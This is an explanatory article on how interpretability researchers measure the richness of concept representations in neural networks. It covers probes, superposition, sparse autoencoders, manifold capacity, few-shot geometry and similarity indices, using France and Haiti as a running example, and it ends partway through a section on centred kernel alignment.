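# Measuring the richness of concept representations in learned AI models

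## What it means for a model to represent a concept in detail or in general

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It turns each word it receives into a long list of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, have found that these lists carry information about people, places, animals, emotions and much else. The lists may carry far more information about some things than others. For example, a model might distinguish a hundred aspects of France but only a handful of aspects of Haiti, and people tend to call its representation of France "richer". Can researchers measure this difference from the numbers, and would the measurement still be meaningful for two concepts as different as a city and a virtue?

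### Activations, clouds and directions

Suppose a model reads two sentences, "The flood damaged two bridges in northern France" and the same sentence with Haiti in place of France. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. Each vector passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. After twenty layers, the vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything those layers added. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this running sum as the shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information.

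An activation is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer. The token "Haiti" has one activation per layer, and the model computes a new set for each sentence. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains that the vector starts with only general information about the word. Later layers add information from the preceding words, so by the middle of the model the activation at "Haiti" may also reflect a flood and bridges mentioned earlier.

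Suppose an investigator collects a thousand sentences about France and records the activation at the word "France" at one layer. Each activation is a vector, often of several thousand numbers, and is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The thousand points form an activation cloud, and a thousand sentences about Haiti give another. Most proposals for measuring richness start from a cloud's position, spread or shape.

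The investigator can also subtract the average of the Haiti cloud from the average of the France cloud to get a concept direction, a line along which activations shift as a text becomes more about France and less about Haiti. Under the linear representation hypothesis, models store concepts along such lines, so an activation's position on the line reflects how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples in which a model spreads a concept over several dimensions or combines features nonlinearly.

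"Concept" here means the category as the investigator labelled it, which may differ from the categories the model uses. A set of labelled sentences specifies what Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, calls the extension of a concept, the collection of things that fall under it, but not its meaning. A thousand sentences about Haiti are also sentences about a Caribbean country, so a direction found using them may represent either idea. Räz gives the example of an image network that may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane.

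### Probes, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a label from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limits. An investigator could check whether a model represents where countries lie by training a probe on activations for eighty country names, each labeled "Caribbean" or "elsewhere", and then testing it on forty other countries. The test countries need to be new because a probe trained on Haiti could label Haiti correctly just by learning which region of the activation space corresponds to it. Success on new countries shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

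Failure is just as hard to interpret because of superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions France", that the model computes or represents. A model of the world's text has to keep track of far more than 4,000 features, but a space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that models store the extra features along directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this effect in small artificial networks that compressed a vector into a shorter one and then recovered it.

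Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, which fits the two countries well. Let f₁ be 1 when a sentence mentions France and 0 otherwise, let f₂ do the same for Haiti, and let each country turn up independently with probability p. Store both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that treats positive and negative values of h separately will read +1 as France and −1 as Haiti. It goes wrong only when a sentence mentions both, since h is then 0 and looks like a sentence about neither. The share of the variance of each feature that this decoder recovers is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99% when p is one in a hundred. The best linear decoder recovers exactly half, however rare the two countries are. Most probes are linear, so an investigator could find a mediocre probe score for a feature that the model stores almost perfectly.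 (A real model would do badly to pair these two countries, whose shared history puts them in the same sentences. The trick suits features that seldom occur together.)

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo this mixing. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rebuild each activation of the first from a few active units out of a very large dictionary. Training penalises both the error of the rebuilt vector and the total activity of the units. Each unit is called a latent and has its own direction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the originals. For the sentence about the flood,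 one might hope to find separate latents for Haiti, natural disasters and bridges. Beckmann and Queloz note that it is still debated whether latents correspond to features that the model itself uses.

### Detail, generality and prominence

"Richness" runs together at least three properties that these tools can pick up.

Detail is the number of distinctions or attributes within a concept that the representation preserves. Suppose a model's activations at "France" differ depending on whether the sentence is about Brittany or Provence, a strike or a harvest, 1789 or 1989. If its activations at "Haiti" differ only by noise in comparable sentences, the model represents France in more detail.

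Generality is the range of contexts, topics or languages that a single representation of a concept covers. The best-known example is a latent that Templeton and colleagues found for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although they had trained the SAE on text alone. Another of their latents responds both to code with a security flaw and to general discussion of security flaws.

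Prominence is the share of the activations' total variance that the concept accounts for. It depends on how far the activations move when the concept changes, and a large movement can carry very little information.

A model can represent a concept in detail without representing it in general, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model learned about Haiti only from English encyclopaedia articles. When it reads English text, its activations preserve twenty attributes of the country. But the Haitian Creole name, "Ayiti", produces an activation in an unrelated part of the space, where none of the twenty can be found, so the representation is detailed but not general. Now suppose a second model produces exactly the same vector for "Haiti", "Ayiti" and a photograph of the flag, regardless of the rest of the input. Its representation of Haiti is fully general, but it preserves no distinction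 between one mention of the country and another.

Suppose an activation consists of eleven numbers. The first is +10 when the sentence is about France and −10 when it is about Haiti. Each of the other ten is +1 or −1 and encodes an independent yes-or-no fact about the sentence, such as whether it concerns politics or whether its events took place before 1900. If all these alternatives are equally common, the first number has a variance of 100 and the others have a variance of 1 each. The country is therefore the most prominent feature, with 100/110, or 91%, of the total variance, but it distinguishes only two kinds of sentence. The other ten numbers account for the remaining 9% and together distinguish 1,024 kinds.

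*Representation biases* (2025) describes a network trained to output two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, using the same kind of simple read-out from its last hidden layer. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one around 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns that many standard analyses favour high-variance features, sometimes without their users noticing. Ranking the two features by variance would put the easy one far ahead, even though the network needed both equally.

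The three properties can increase together. A country mentioned very often in the training text may well gain on all three. But showing this would require measuring each property separately, since a single "richness score" would hide whether they increase together.

### The other meaning of "rich"

Machine-learning theorists already use "richness" to mean something else. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) describes a "richness scale" for the training of very wide networks, based on how much the hidden representations change as the network learns. At the lazy end, they hardly change. The network fits its data through tiny adjustments and, as *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) showed, behaves like a linear model although it is not one. At the rich end, the hidden representations change substantially to suit the task.

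Rich training in this sense does not necessarily give better results. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024; ICLR 2026), Nam, Fonseca and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits with the correct answer written into the first ten pixels. In the test images, those pixels held random answers. The richly trained network relied on the ten pixels and did poorly. The lazy network, in which only the last layer had learned anything, used the whole image and did better.

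The metric in that paper compares a network's activations just before the last layer with its outputs just after it, on a scale from 0 (richest) to 1. It reaches 0 when the last hidden layer retains only the few dimensions that the output requires. The metric gives one score for the whole network, not separate scores for concepts such as France or Haiti. For a network that sorts sentences by country without error, a score of 0 would even mean that all sentences about the same country had identical activations in that layer, with no detail left within the concept.

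### Four comparisons, from easier to harder

How hard it is to compare two representations depends mostly on what stays the same between them.

Following one concept through the layers of one model is the easiest case, because the sentences, the word and its frequency in the training text are fixed and only the layer changes. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) followed image classes this way, with a linear probe at every layer, and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth. Comparing layers is still difficult because each layer adds to the vector, so its overall size can drift.

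A comparison of France in two models can use the same sentences for both, but the models' vectors don't share a coordinate system. One model may use vectors of 2,000 numbers and the other 8,000. The individual numbers don't correspond either. Barez and colleagues point out that one can rotate the axes of a transformer's running sum without changing the computation, so the seventeenth number in one model has no natural counterpart in the other. The two models may also split "Haiti" into tokens differently.

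When we compare how a single model represents France and Haiti, the two representations share a coordinate system, and we can look for the same attributes in each, since both countries have a capital, a currency and an official language. But one name may be much more frequent than the other or take more tokens, and these differences can affect the geometry of the representations in ways that look like a difference in richness. This problem already arises in the comparison of country names in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022).

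Concepts of different kinds have different attributes. Port-au-Prince has a population and a latitude, a horse has a gait and a diet, and honesty has none of these. Suppose a probe recovers nine attributes of Port-au-Prince and four of honesty. These counts are hard to compare without some account of how many attributes there were to find and what makes two of them equal in weight. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the property its users take it to measure.

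### What a usable measure has to provide

Whatever the comparison, a measure should give the same score when repeated. A new sample of a thousand sentences about Haiti should give nearly the same score as the old one, and any difference should be much smaller than the gap between the scores for Haiti and France. The score should also stay nearly the same when researchers retrain a probe or an SAE from a different random starting point. Barez and colleagues list instability across such retraining among the known failures of SAEs.

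The score should also ignore changes of scale that don't affect the model's output. If one multiplies every activation at a layer by ten and divides the weights applied to them by ten, the model produces the same text. Templeton and colleagues rescale activations to a standard average size before they train an SAE. Nam and colleagues show how a scale-sensitive measure can mislead. They trained a network under conditions that shrank its weights and taught it almost nothing, so its accuracy on ten digits stayed at about 10%, which is chance. An older measure of how tightly the classes cluster nevertheless fell from 120,000 to less than a trillionth, which its users would interpret as a move towards rich training. Prominence doesn't change when all activations are rescaled together, but it does change when only one is. If one divides only the France-or-Haiti number in the invented example by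 ten and multiplies the weights applied to it by ten, that number's share falls from 91% to 9% while the output stays the same.

The hardest requirement to meet is a demonstrated link between the representation and what the model can do with the concept. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. At the lowest level, a decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations. At a higher level, intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. At the highest, an account of the feature predicts behaviour that was not used to construct the account. A probe alone supports only the lower levels. The Golden Gate Bridge latent supports a higher-level claim, because Templeton and colleagues found that increasing its activation changed the model's output. Beckmann and Queloz report that when a user asked the altered model for the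 highest-calorie food at McDonald's, it named the bridge.

The corresponding test for France and Haiti has two parts. If a score indicates that the model represents France in more detail than Haiti, the model should be able to answer more detailed questions about France than about Haiti. And if an investigator removes the directions that the score for France is based on, those answers should get worse while answers about other things stay the same.

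## How much room theory says a network can give a concept

Under superposition, features have to share the dimensions of a layer. Perhaps a model represents France more richly than Haiti because France gets a larger share of the layer. Some theorists calculate such a share by dividing the dimensions among individual features. Others start from whole activation clouds and calculate how many concepts a layer can keep apart, or how well it supports learning a new concept from a few examples. These two cloud calculations lead to opposite conclusions about whether a cloud should have many dimensions or few.

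### Fractions of a dimension

In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*, each feature i has a vector Wᵢ, which is what the feature adds to the compressed activation when it is present. The investigators had invented the features, so they knew every vector and could calculate each feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The numerator is the squared length of the feature's vector, Wᵢ. The denominator is the sum, over all features including i, of the squared length of each feature vector's projection onto the direction of Wᵢ. (Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1.) If a feature is at right angles to all the others, only its own vector contributes to the denominator, so the fraction equals 1 and the feature has a whole dimension to itself.

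In the earlier example, France is at +1 and Haiti at −1 on a single line. France's overlap with itself is 1, and its squared overlap with Haiti is also 1, so its dimensionality is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Haiti's is the same. If three features of length 1 lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, each pair has an overlap of −1/2, which squares to 1/4. Each feature therefore has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 of a dimension, and together the three use up the plane's two dimensions. Five features in a regular pentagon have 2/5 of a dimension each.

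The trained networks formed shapes like these. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the four most important formed two opposed pairs. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon. Changing the frequency of just one feature also changed the pentagon. As that feature became more common, the other vectors moved away from its vector. Once it was about two and a half times rarer than the rest, the network dropped it and the remaining four formed opposed pairs.

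Multiplying all the vectors by the same number doesn't change their dimensionality, so dimensionality passes the scale test from the previous section. It also differs from prominence. In the invented activation of eleven numbers, the France-or-Haiti feature had 91% of the variance, but each of the eleven features has a dimensionality of exactly 1.

The number of dimensions a feature takes up does not measure detail either. If France and Haiti point in opposite directions, they have half a dimension each, and a suitable decoder can still recover both almost perfectly if they are rare. Two features that point in the same direction also have half a dimension each, because squaring removes the sign, but no decoder can tell them apart. The toy networks produced this second case when two features tended to occur together and there was room for only one, storing their sum and losing their difference.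 A country's attributes tend to occur together, so a model short of room might merge "French strikes" and "French pension reform" into one direction. The two would then take up as much room as an opposed pair while preserving less.

With more room, the same networks separated features that occur together. One network had ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, and the features in each set always appeared together. The vectors within each set were almost at right angles to one another, while vectors from different sets overlapped. If language models do the same, the attributes of France would interfere little with one another and more with features from unrelated texts.

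### Which features get the room

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) studied how best to divide a layer's dimensions among features. They called dimensionality "capacity" and proved that the capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions. The best division minimizes the loss, a measure of the network's error that training reduces. In that division, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than that even at a full dimension, and gets none if even the first bit of capacity would reduce it by less.

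They worked this out exactly for a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², where the weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The best capacity is

Cᵢ = [(κ − 1)/(κ − 3)] · vᵢ/λ − 2/(κ − 3),

cut off at 0 and 1. Here λ is the price of room, which adjusts until the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. The kurtosis κ is the average of xᵢ⁴ when the feature has a variance of 1, and it is high for features that are usually zero.

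A feature that is zero except in one input out of 23, where it has a fixed size and a random sign, has a kurtosis of 23, and the formula becomes Cᵢ = 1.1vᵢ/λ − 0.1. If five such features, with importances 2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.18 and 0.05, have two dimensions between them, λ is about 1 and their capacities are 1, 0.56, 0.34, 0.10 and 0. Raising the first feature's importance from 2 to 20 would not change the capacities, since it already has a whole dimension. If the features were present in a third of inputs or more, their kurtosis would be at most 3 and sharing dimensions would never help, so the two most important features would get a dimension each and the other three would get none.

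The all-or-nothing pattern also appears in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which trained toy networks on 1,000 features of unequal frequency. More frequent features tended to have longer vectors, but most lengths were close to either 0 or 1. If language models behave this way, France and Haiti would differ mostly in how many of their features the model stores, and only a little in how much room each stored feature has.

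### How many features fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many dimensions a layer needs to hold n features if each input contains at most k of them and a linear probe must read each one to within a fixed error. They proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log n is enough, and that not many fewer would do, since the minimum grows at least as fast as (k²/log k) · log(n/k).

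So many features fit because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. A probe for France picks up a little of every other feature present in the text. If at most k features are present and the probe picks up less than ε/k of each, the total error stays below ε. Overlaps between random vectors shrink with the square root of the number of dimensions, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

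Suppose a present feature has the value 1 and the probe's error must stay below one half, so that present and absent features never get mixed up. If at most ten features are present at a time, the construction in the proof needs about 23,000 dimensions for a million features and about 34,000 for a billion. If up to twenty can be present, it needs about 91,000 for a million features. With this many dimensions, the error stays below one half even in the worst case, when every overlap shifts the probe's reading in the same direction. Overlaps usually cancel in part, so a smaller layer would be enough for most inputs.

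A non-linear decoder can work with a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), a classical result that Garg and colleagues use for comparison. Doubling k, the number of features present, then roughly doubles the dimensions needed, while for a linear decoder it roughly quadruples them. So linear probes might do worse on a sentence with many facts about France than on one with few, even if the model has stored every fact. Adding an offset and a simple threshold to the probe barely helps.

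Garg and colleagues also separate the vector that stores a feature from the vector that reads it. If a two-number activation stores "France" as (1, 0) and "wine" as (1, 1), the two vectors are only 45 degrees apart. But a probe for France with weights (1, −1) gives 1 for France and 0 for wine, and a probe for wine with weights (0, 1) gives 0 for France and 1 for wine. Both features can be read perfectly, yet the dimensionality formula gives France 0.5 and wine 0.8. These scores are below 1 because the formula in effect uses each feature's storage vector as its probe. Scherlis and colleagues show that capacity equals the squared correlation between a feature and the output of that probe.

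In the most extreme construction in Garg and colleagues' proofs, every feature is linearly readable even though all the storage vectors point in nearly the same direction and each is nearly perpendicular to the vector that reads it. (This can't happen if all the vectors have lengths close to 1.) A small angle between the concept directions for two countries is therefore weak evidence that the model confuses them.

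All these quantities depend on the true list of features. In the one-line example, an investigator who listed France but not Haiti would calculate a dimensionality of 1 for France, when the right answer is 1/2. Omitting a feature can only raise the result, because each feature adds to the denominator. The bounds also require the number of features and the largest number present at once. Nobody has such a list for a language model. One could use the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead, but the results would then depend on the autoencoder's dictionary as well as the model. *Toy Models of Superposition* cautions that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

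### How many clouds a layer can keep apart

Theories about activation clouds avoid the problem because they need only activations and the investigator's labels. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, imagine labelling each concept's cloud "yes" or "no" by the toss of a coin. Can a flat boundary put every point of every "yes" cloud on one side and every point of every "no" cloud on the other? With few clouds it almost always can, and above a critical number it almost never can. Manifold capacity is that critical number divided by the number of dimensions. ("Manifold" is their word for the cloud.)

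If each cloud is a single point, the capacity is 2, so 4,000 dimensions can separate about 8,000 concepts. If each cloud instead stretches without limit in D directions, the boundary has to run parallel to every cloud's D directions to avoid cutting through a cloud. Each of these directions leaves one dimension fewer for separating the clouds, so the capacity falls to 2/(1 + 2D). With D = 10, the same 4,000 dimensions can separate only about 381 concepts.

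Real clouds lie between these limits, and only some of their points affect the result. For a given set of labels, the position of the boundary depends on one point per cloud, which Chung and colleagues call its anchor point. Different labels give different anchor points. The radius R of a cloud is the typical distance of its anchor points from their centre, relative to the distance of the centre from the origin. The dimension D is roughly the number of directions over which the anchor points spread. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, give a simple approximation:

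capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D

| Radius R | Dimension D | Capacity | Concepts separable in 4,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.2 | 800 |

Capacity falls as the radius or the dimension grows. The approximation fails for very small clouds, where it rises without limit even though the true capacity can't exceed 2.

The first and last rows have the same capacity but quite different geometry. Chou and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on simple decision tasks from neuroscience. Networks with different initial connections ended up with about the same capacity. Some had clouds with a large radius and a low dimension, and others had the reverse, which measuring capacity alone would not have shown.

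*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) applied the theory to five language models, including BERT and the first GPT. For each of the 80 most frequent words in a collection of text, it took 50 occurrences in different contexts and calculated the capacity at every layer. It did the same for parts of speech, kinds of named entity and other categories. BERT learned by filling in hidden words, so its activations could be collected with the word either replaced by a placeholder or left visible. When the word was hidden, the clouds for the missing words became easier to separate from layer to layer, and their radius and dimension fell. When the word was visible, capacity was highest at the start and then dropped sharply, while radius and dimension rose.

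The second result matters most for comparing France and Haiti, because an investigator would normally record activations at the visible word. All occurrences of "France" enter the model with nearly the same vector, so their cloud starts very small and is easy to separate from others. It then spreads as the layers add information from the sentence. Some of that information may be what people mean by detail, such as whether the sentence is about a strike or a harvest. A representation that is richer in this sense would have a lower capacity. But the spread could equally come from grammar or the word's position in the sentence, and capacity can't distinguish these from detail.

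Chou and colleagues do use capacity to measure richness, but they mean the richness of training, or how much training changes a network's hidden representations. In image networks and small two-layer networks, capacity after training was higher when the training setup pushed harder for such changes. Networks pushed hardest while learning ten image categories still did well on those ten, but a linear probe trained on their activations became much worse at telling apart a hundred other categories. In one type of network, this was mainly because the new categories' clouds had a larger radius and their directions of spread lined up more with the centres of other clouds. In another type, the main reason was that the clouds had a higher dimension.

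Manifold capacity describes a set of concepts, so France has no capacity of its own. An investigator can calculate a radius and a dimension for France alone, but in the version that Chou and colleagues use, France's anchor points depend on the other clouds in the set. Its radius and dimension could therefore change if the investigator replaced Belgium with Japan.

### Learning a concept from a few examples

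Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, study a simple way of learning two new concepts, a and b. Take m examples of each and average their activations to get two prototypes. Then assign every new example to the nearer prototype. The predicted share of mistakes on new examples of a is H(SNR_a), where H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The main terms of the signal-to-noise ratio are

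SNR_a = ½ · [‖Δx₀‖² + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(D_a·m) + ‖Δx₀·U_b‖²/m + ‖Δx₀·U_a‖²]

The signal, ‖Δx₀‖², is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds divided by R_a², the mean squared radius of cloud a. Clouds are easier to distinguish when their centres are far apart relative to their size.

The bias, R_b²/R_a² − 1, is negative when a is the larger cloud. A prototype averaged from a few scattered points usually lies some way from the true centre, and tends to lie further away when the cloud is larger. New examples of the larger concept are therefore too often assigned to the other concept. Because the bias is divided by m, it matters less with more examples.

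The dimension D_a is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the cloud spreads along. A cloud that spreads equally in ten directions has D_a = 10, and unequal spread gives a lower value. The noise contains D_a as 1/D_a, so a higher dimension means fewer mistakes. In a cloud with few dimensions, a new example may be very close to one training example and far from the next. With many dimensions, these distances are all about the same, so a modest difference between the centres is enough to classify the new example.

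The last two terms measure how far each cloud spreads along the line between the centres, which is the overlap between signal and noise. U_a and U_b contain the directions in which the two clouds spread, weighted by how far each cloud extends along them. The term for cloud a isn't divided by m, because new examples vary along that line however well one knows the centres. Even unlimited examples don't remove this source of error for the prototype method.

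For two clouds of equal size with no overlap of this kind, whose centres are a squared distance of 0.5 apart, the formula reduces to SNR = 0.25 × √(D_a·m). With one example of each concept and D_a = 4, the prototype method misclassifies 31% of new examples. The error falls to 11% with D_a = 25 and to 0.6% with D_a = 100. With D_a still at 4 but five examples of each concept, it is 13%. In this special case, quadrupling the dimension reduces the error exactly as much as quadrupling the number of examples.

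Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet50, an image network trained on 1,000 categories, using 1,000 others absent from its training, such as coatis and numbats. Given five images of each of two new categories, the method classified further images correctly 98.6% of the time, and given one of each, 92.0%. Chance is 50%, and an untrained copy of the network reached 56% from five images. The formula closely predicted the errors for individual pairs, including some lopsided ones. With one training image of each of two flowers, the method correctly classified 87% of new prairie gentians but only 44% of new plumbagos, which is worse than chance. The bias term explains this asymmetry.

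*Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* later applied the theory to the layers of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and reported patterns across the layers that are unique to language models.

### Why a high dimension can help or hurt

Suppose the clouds for France and Haiti have the same radius, but France's has 25 dimensions and Haiti's has 4. The approximation for manifold capacity implies that a layer could separate only about a sixth as many concepts with clouds like France's as with clouds like Haiti's. But the few-shot formula implies that France is easier to recognise from a single example, with an error of 11% compared with 31% for Haiti. Sorscher and colleagues note that the few-shot result conflicts with the earlier capacity theory.

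Part of the explanation is that the two theories define dimension slightly differently. Manifold capacity counts the directions over which the anchor points spread, whereas the participation ratio covers the whole cloud. But the main difference is the task. Manifold capacity requires a boundary that classifies every point of many clouds correctly, under labels unrelated to their meaning, and each extra direction of spread gives a cloud another way to cross that boundary. The few-shot task involves two concepts and tolerates some mistakes, so only the typical point matters, and typical points are more predictable in high dimensions. This advantage of high dimension fades as the number of examples grows, because the 1/D_a term shrinks.

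The two effects can appear in the same network. In Sorscher and colleagues' image networks, the dimension of the clouds increased greatly in the early layers and fell in the last few, while the distance between centres rose sharply towards the end. Few-shot learning improved throughout, first because of the dimension and then because of the distance. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) reports that dimension accounted for the differences in few-shot accuracy between most layers of artificial networks, while the distance between centres accounted for the differences between regions of the human visual cortex.

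So if France's cloud has more dimensions than Haiti's, whether that is good or bad depends on the task. The extra dimensions are also not by themselves evidence of more detail. They might encode regions, periods and events in France, or they might encode sentence length, and both formulas would give the same result in either case.

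## What experiments with known features show about variance and similarity

It is hard to tell when a measure has missed one of a language model's features without a full list of them. In a small artificial network, researchers can choose the features themselves. If the network answers every test question about two features correctly, it must represent both, so researchers can check whether a measure detects both.

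### One easy feature and one hard feature

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann ran a large set of such experiments for *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. In the simplest, the network receives a row of zeros and ones and gives two yes-or-no answers, one for an easy feature and one for a hard feature. The easy feature is the value of one input, and the hard feature is the parity of four others, which is 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The remaining inputs are noise. The easy feature is linear, since the network can compute it by giving weight to only one input. No weighted sum of the inputs gives the parity, because changing one of the four from 0 to 1 raises the answer in some cases and lowers it in others, depending on the other three.

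The network has four hidden layers, and it computes both answers from the last of them with the same kind of linear read-out. After training, it answered both questions perfectly on new inputs. To measure each feature's prominence in the last hidden layer, the investigators predicted each activation from the value of the feature alone and compared the errors with the total variance:

R² = 1 − (mean squared distance from activation to prediction) / (mean squared distance from activation to overall average)

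By this formula, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but the variance due to that feature kept growing long after accuracy on it had reached its ceiling, especially while the network was improving on the hard one.

Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variance in a cloud of activations, and its top two components did not capture the hard feature. Plotted on those components, the activations formed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature. When the investigators kept only those two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard feature. In networks with more easy features, each extra one moved the hard feature one component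 lower in the ranking by variance.

Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the network uses the small share of variance that belongs to the hard feature. They subtracted the activation predicted when the feature is absent from the one predicted when it is present, and added multiples of this difference to the network's activations. This could flip every answer about the hard feature without changing any about the easy one, unless the change to the activations was extremely large. The same procedure worked for the easy feature, but it required a larger change.

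### Where the difference comes from

Part of the gap in explained variance comes from the order in which the network learns the features. Training a network on the hard feature first and adding the easy one later narrowed the gap, though the easy feature still explained more variance.

A feature's variance also depends on how common the feature is. Networks that learned two equally difficult features, one present in half the examples and the other in a tenth, had perfect accuracy on both, but the rarer feature accounted for less of the variance in their activations. One suggested explanation is that common features get more training updates and so are learned earlier. Part of the gap, though, follows from how variance is calculated. If a yes-or-no feature shifts the activations by a fixed amount, its variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of examples that have it. This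 product is 0.25 for a feature present in half the examples and 0.09 for one present in a tenth.

In transformers that reported several features in sequence, the features reported earlier generally explained more variance near the output, as did features with more possible values. For example, in a task with English sentences, a noun's identity explained far more variance than whether it was singular or plural. In this one case, prominence went together with detail, since a feature with more values makes more distinctions.

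Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that produce different activations. Suppose networks A and B must each report whether a sentence mentions exactly one of France and Haiti. Network A computes whether the sentence mentions at least one of the countries and whether it mentions both, then subtracts the second value from the first. Network B computes whether the sentence mentions only France and whether it mentions only Haiti, then adds the two values. Network C has the easier task of reporting whether the sentence mentions France.

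| Sentence mentions | Exactly one? | Network A (either, both) | Network B (only France, only Haiti) | Network C (France) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | no | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| only France | yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| only Haiti | yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| both | no | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

Networks A and B give the same answers, but A's activations are the same for "only France" and "only Haiti", while B's are the same for "neither" and "both". No transformation, linear or otherwise, can therefore turn either network's activations into the other's. If the four kinds of sentence are equally common, "exactly one" explains only a third of the variance in each network's activations, although a linear read-out recovers it perfectly. The other two thirds come from the steps by which the network reaches its answer, rather than from noise. In C, "France" explains all the variance.

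To allow for this, the researchers gave each pattern of the hard feature's inputs its own label and measured how much variance the labels explained together. (In networks A and B, the share would rise from a third to the whole.) When the network had learned both features at the same time, the easy feature still explained much more variance. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more. The two causes together therefore account for most of the gap in these small networks.

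Easy features do not always account for more variance than hard ones, so simply discounting them would not correct the measurement. In ResNets, a type of image network, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, even though the networks learned colour first. When the images also contained other objects that the network had to ignore, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape. In some small networks, the hard feature also accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one under dropout, a common training method that randomly switches off units.

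### Comparing networks by their similarity tables

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, uses distances to compare two networks that lack a shared coordinate system. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the basic table, which has a row and a column for each stimulus. Each cell contains the dissimilarity between the activations for two stimuli. The investigator makes one table for each system, using the same stimuli, and then correlates the tables. *Representational geometry* explains that this removes the need to match individual units across systems, which can be difficult.

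With the four kinds of sentence as stimuli, each network's table has six different pairs. These are the squared distances:

| Pair | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither – only France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| neither – only Haiti | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| neither – both | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| only France – only Haiti | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| only France – both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| only Haiti – both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

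The correlation between A and B is −1, the lowest possible value, although the two networks answer the same question and always agree. The correlation between A and C, which answer different questions, is 0. RSA therefore ranks A as more similar to C than to B.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a related index that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Let X contain the activations of one network, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, and let Y contain those of the other network for the same stimuli. Subtract each column's average. The linear version of CKA is then

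CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

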